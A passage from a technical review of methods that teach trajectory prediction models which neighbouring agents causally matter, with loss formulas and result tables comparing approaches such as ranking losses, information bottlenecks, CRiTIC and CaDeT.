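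Training with human labels reduced relative sensitivity only slightly. Roelofs and colleagues moved about 30,000 labelled scenes into the training set and dropped only non-causal agents from them. For the version of MultiPath++ that predicts only the recording vehicle, minADE fell from 0.395 to 0.373 m, but relative sensitivity fell only from 38.0% to 37.0%. The ordinary training set has 487,000 scenes, so the labels may have covered too few to make much difference.

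The retrained models were tested only by removing non-causal agents. The results therefore show that the models relied somewhat less on irrelevant neighbours, but not whether they made better use of relevant ones.

### Teaching a model which neighbours matter most

Rahimi and colleagues could train on the effects themselves, because their simulator shows how far the target's path moves when each neighbour disappears. They ran the model's encoder on the full scene and on the scene without neighbour $i$, which gave two vectors, $p_\varnothing$ and $p_i$. The distance between them is

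$$d_i = 1 - \frac{p_\varnothing^\top p_i}{\lVert p_\varnothing\rVert\,\lVert p_i\rVert}$$

This is zero if the vectors point the same way. It should be small for a neighbour with no influence on the target and large for one who makes the target change course.

Their contrastive loss needs to know only whether each neighbour is causal:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} = -\log\frac{e^{d^+/\tau}}{e^{d^+/\tau} + \sum_k e^{d_k/\tau}}$$

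Here $d^+$ is the distance after removing a causal neighbour, the $d_k$ are the distances after removing non-causal ones, and $\tau$ sets how strongly differences between these distances count. The loss falls as $d^+$ grows relative to the $d_k$. It doesn't distinguish causal neighbours with a slight effect from those with a large one.

The ranking loss does. It compares two neighbours, where $i$ has the smaller true effect and $j$ the larger:

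$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ranking}} = \max(0,\; d_i - d_j + m)$$

The margin $m$ is the amount by which $d_j$ should exceed $d_i$. In the example of the square, removing the elderly man moved the target's path by 0.60 m and removing the woman moved it by 0.80 m. Suppose the encoder gives distances of 0.40 for him and 0.35 for her, and the margin is 0.10. The loss is 0.40 − 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.15, so training pushes his distance down and hers up. Once the distances reach 0.30 and 0.45, the sum is −0.05 and the loss is zero. The contrastive loss would not compare these two neighbours, since both are causal.

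The ranking loss trains a model only on the order of the effects, so the model could still predict shifts that are far too small. Rahimi and colleagues therefore also measured the average causal error, the gap between predicted and simulated effects. Fine-tuning AutoBots with either loss reduced this error, and the ranking loss reduced it more, for both small and large effects. The ranking loss also did better than dropping non-causal agents during training. The fine-tuned model predicted paths more accurately in denser crowds and in a narrow street, neither of which was in its training data.

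In simulation, training changed how the model responded to individual neighbours. This supports the idea that ordinary training fails partly because it never includes the same scene with someone missing. But considerable causal errors remained, and Rahimi and colleagues doubt that extra supervision alone can fix them. They suggest building more structure into the network to handle influence that passes through a third person.

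### From simulated crowds to real scenes

Real recordings contain no measured effects, so Rahimi and colleagues trained one encoder on two tasks at once:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{real}} + \alpha L_{\text{sim}}$$

The first term is the ordinary prediction loss on real paths. The second is the contrastive or ranking loss on simulated scenes, weighted by $\alpha$. The table gives the ADE of AutoBots on ETH-UCY, in metres, after training on different shares of the real data.

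| Training | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real data only | 0.539 | 0.525 | 0.517 |
| Simulated paths as ordinary examples | 0.542 | 0.523 | 0.507 |
| Contrastive loss | 0.532 | 0.520 | 0.509 |
| Ranking loss | 0.516 | 0.499 | 0.494 |

With the ranking loss, a model trained on a quarter of the real data matched the ordinary model trained on all of it, and one trained on half the data beat every other method. Adding simulated paths to the training data without the ranking loss reduced the error by 1 cm at most, so the loss doesn't help just by providing more examples. The gains are still small, and all these errors are close to the 0.52 m that other studies report for constant-velocity prediction.

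On a dataset of basketball rebounds, the ranking loss lowered the ADE by 3%, from 0.562 to 0.544 m, while adding simulated paths as ordinary examples raised it slightly. It is somewhat surprising that the simulator helped, because its walkers avoid or follow one another on the way to their goals, whereas basketball defenders often try to get in an opponent's way.

Lower error on real data doesn't show that the model used neighbours better, and the results by scene give some reason to doubt it. With all the real data, the ranking loss reduced the error by 11% on Hotel but by only 2% on Univ. *Trustworthy Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction via Pattern-Aware Interaction Modeling* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Hotel as a scene of mostly straight paths and sparse interactions, and says interactions dominate in the UCY data, which includes Univ. If the model had improved by handling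 interactions better, the gain should have been larger on Univ. The extra task may have made the encoder less prone to overfitting in general. Deleting the neighbours from the models trained with and without the ranking loss would have been a more direct test.

### Limiting the information from neighbours

Jost and colleagues tried a method that needs neither labels nor a simulator. They inserted a module that compresses the information about neighbours before the rest of the network receives it. The module, called a conditional information bottleneck, aims to minimise

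$$-I(F; Z \mid P) + \beta\, I(N; Z \mid P)$$

where $F$ is the target's future, $P$ its own past, $N$ the information about neighbours and $Z$ the compressed version. The mutual information $I(A; B \mid C)$ is the amount by which learning $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$ for someone who already knows $C$.

The first term rewards the module for keeping information that helps to predict the target's future beyond what the target's own past shows. The second penalises it for all the information it keeps about the neighbours, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. At the street corner, the pedestrian's position would be worth keeping if it helped to predict whether the car will stop. Keeping the parked van's position would add to the penalty without improving the prediction.

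However, a coincidence in the training data also helps to predict the target's future on that data, so training encourages the module to keep it. The bottleneck can filter out useless information, but it cannot detect information that will cause prediction errors later.

The effect on minADE, in metres, was mixed:

| Model | Without bottleneck | With bottleneck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MTR | 0.673 | 0.664 |
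| EDA | 0.654 | 0.640 |
| QEANet | 1.053 | 1.042 |
| LAformer | 0.948 | 0.985 |
| BeTop | 0.988 | 1.018 |

MTR and EDA improved slightly, but by more than the variation between training runs. QEANet's gain was within that variation, and LAformer and BeTop got worse.

Jost and colleagues also repeated their tests of reliance. QEANet improved by a similar amount with all neighbours removed, so most of its gain didn't come from better use of neighbours. Harmful neighbours increased its error by 6.5 cm, down from 9.2 cm, but more than half of that reduction came from the model doing worse when it received only the helpful neighbours.

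In Jost and colleagues' figures, the benefit of having neighbours rose negligibly for EDA, from 16.8 to 17.1 cm, and fell for MTR, from 19.3 to 17.2 cm, although they write that it increased for both.

The bottleneck improved LAformer's negative log-likelihood from 36.9 to 35.7, but strangely, removing all the neighbours improved it further, to 34.0. Without the bottleneck, removing them had made the score worse. With the bottleneck, LAformer also became much less sensitive to noise in the recorded paths, which could simply mean that it was using its input less.

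The removal tests point the same way. The table shows the average change in error per scene.

| Model | Causal agents removed | Non-causal agents removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MTR | 61.7% | 12.7% |
| MTR with bottleneck | 58.1% | 11.6% |
| EDA | 72.7% | 17.0% |
| EDA with bottleneck | 65.6% | 14.8% |

Both columns fell by similar proportions, whereas ideally only the last column would have fallen. The bottleneck therefore seems mainly to have weakened the models' response to neighbours in general.

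The bottleneck didn't make separately trained copies of MTR agree on which neighbours help, and causal agents improved the predictions no more often than before. But among the causal agents that helped all five copies, the average reduction in negative log-likelihood rose from about 0.5 to about 3. The bottleneck could have strengthened the response to a few useful neighbours, although the agents in this group may not be the same as before. Jost and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck improves robustness without solving the underlying problem.

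### Selecting agents or features inside the network

Ahmadi and colleagues' model, CRiTIC, builds on MTR and uses a separate causal discovery network to select neighbours. For every pair of agents, this network estimates whether one influences the other, and a penalty during training keeps the number of such links small. The links then control the attention layers in the model's encoder. Where there is no link, training replaces the other agent's information with random noise, so attending to that agent provides no useful information.

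An adjustable threshold determines how many links CRiTIC keeps when it makes predictions. With 4% of all possible links, removing the non-causal agents changed CRiTIC's error by 9.9% per scene, compared with 21.5% for MTR. But its minADE in the original scenes was 0.389 m, compared with MTR's 0.339 m. Keeping 20% of the links raised the change to 16.0% and lowered the minADE to 0.362 m. Part of the robustness therefore came from using fewer neighbours, which also made the predictions less accurate. On Waymo's standard test, however, CRiTIC was about as accurate as MTR, with both models' errors at about 0.60 m.

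Ahmadi and colleagues also compared CRiTIC's links directly with the human labels, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of the agents. CRiTIC scored 0.373, which is far from perfect but clearly better than random guessing. Guessing would score about 0.13, the share of agents that the labellers marked as causal. Causal agents tend to be close, so ranking agents by distance would also beat chance and would have been a useful comparison.

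The abstract also reports an improvement of up to 29% in new domains. This figure refers to the difference in error between familiar and unfamiliar driving scenarios, which was 0.20 m for CRiTIC and 0.28 m for MTR. CRiTIC's difference was smaller mostly because its error in familiar scenarios was higher than MTR's (0.19 m against 0.14 m). Its error in unfamiliar scenarios was only slightly lower (0.39 m against 0.42 m).

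Pourkeshavarz, Zhang and Rasouli (2024), in *CaDeT*, separate features instead of agents. Each attention layer in their model computes two sets of weights from the same scores:

$$\alpha_C = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qk^\top}{\sqrt d}\right), \qquad \alpha_S = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(-\frac{qk^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

The vectors $q$ and $k$ are what the layer compares to decide where to attend, and $d$ is their dimension. An input with a high weight in $\alpha_C$ has a low weight in $\alpha_S$, and vice versa. The model uses $\alpha_C$ to collect features it treats as causal and $\alpha_S$ to collect features it treats as spurious. During training, it repeatedly replaces the spurious features with random variations, whose range depends on how much features vary across a batch of training scenes. Training penalizes the model if its prediction loss varies between replacements. After training,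 the model predicts from the causal features only.

Pourkeshavarz and colleagues report that CaDeT was 92% robust to removing the non-causal agents, meaning that its error changed by 8% per scene. MTR scored 80%. The comparison is probably unfair, because the MTR figures match those that Ahmadi and colleagues give for a copy trained on only 20% of the data. This problem doesn't arise for the models trained to predict only the recording vehicle, which scored 90% and 78%.

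CaDeT was also more accurate than MTR in these tests, so it didn't trade accuracy for robustness. But its features are called "causal" because the designers intended them to be. As with the bottleneck, they could include a coincidence that holds throughout the training data.

Neither study tested what happens when the causal agents are missing. Both models rely less on irrelevant neighbours than MTR does, but only CRiTIC's match with the labels suggests that it uses the right neighbours.

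### Telling the network who interacts

A designer can also specify the interactions instead of leaving the network to learn them. Zhai and colleagues divide the area around a pedestrian into four regions and label the nearest person in each "In Sync" if that person was also the nearest one step earlier, and "Conflict" otherwise. Adding the regions and labels lowered the ADE on ETH-UCY from 0.36 to 0.26 m, with 20 guesses. The labels are misleading, though, because someone walking straight at the target may remain the nearest person in that region throughout and would then count as "In Sync". The 0.36 m baseline was also weak, since a transformer that ignores neighbours scored 0.31 m in the same comparison. The study measured only error, not how much the model came to rely on the labels.

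*Studying the Effect of Explicit Interaction Representations on Learning Scene-level Distributions* (Mészáros, Alonso-Mora and Kober, 2025) compares several ways of specifying interactions within one model. The model connects agents with arrows and predicts each agent's future given the futures of the agents that point to it. If an arrow ran from the pedestrian to the car, the model would predict her path first, then the car's path given hers.

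In one version, the network learned the arrows from the prediction task alone. In others, it was trained to match arrows that a rule drew from the recorded futures. When two agents' paths cross, the crossing rule draws an arrow from the agent that reaches the crossing point first to the other. The hypothetical crossing rule also covers agents whose paths would have crossed if neither had held back, such as a pedestrian waiting at the kerb. The table gives the joint minADE in metres, averaged over five training runs.

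| Arrows | Argoverse | INTERACTION | nuScenes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.21 | 0.66 | 4.43 |
| Learned without a rule | 4.48 | 0.74 | 5.48 |
| Crossing | 2.21 | 0.74 | 4.31 |
| Crossing, reversed | 2.23 | 0.78 | 4.28 |
| Hypothetical crossing | 2.18 | 0.68 | 4.28 |
| Hypothetical crossing, reversed | 2.24 | 0.70 | 4.31 |

Letting the network find the interactions by itself gave some of the worst results. On Argoverse, the standard deviation across runs was 4.56 m, larger than the average error, so at least one run must have had a very large error.

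Reversing the arrows between agents made little difference. The model can mathematically predict either agent first, so this isn't a mistake in itself, but it means the model gained little from information about which agent influenced the other.

The version without arrows did about as well as the best of the others on Argoverse and INTERACTION, and was only 3% worse on nuScenes. The arrows also determine which agents' pasts the model combines, so this version seems to have received no information about neighbours. Neighbours made a bigger difference at one roundabout in a fourth dataset, rounD, where the model had only 971 training examples. There the hypothetical crossing rule lowered the error from 6.33 to 5.67 m, although the version without arrows had the better negative log-likelihood.
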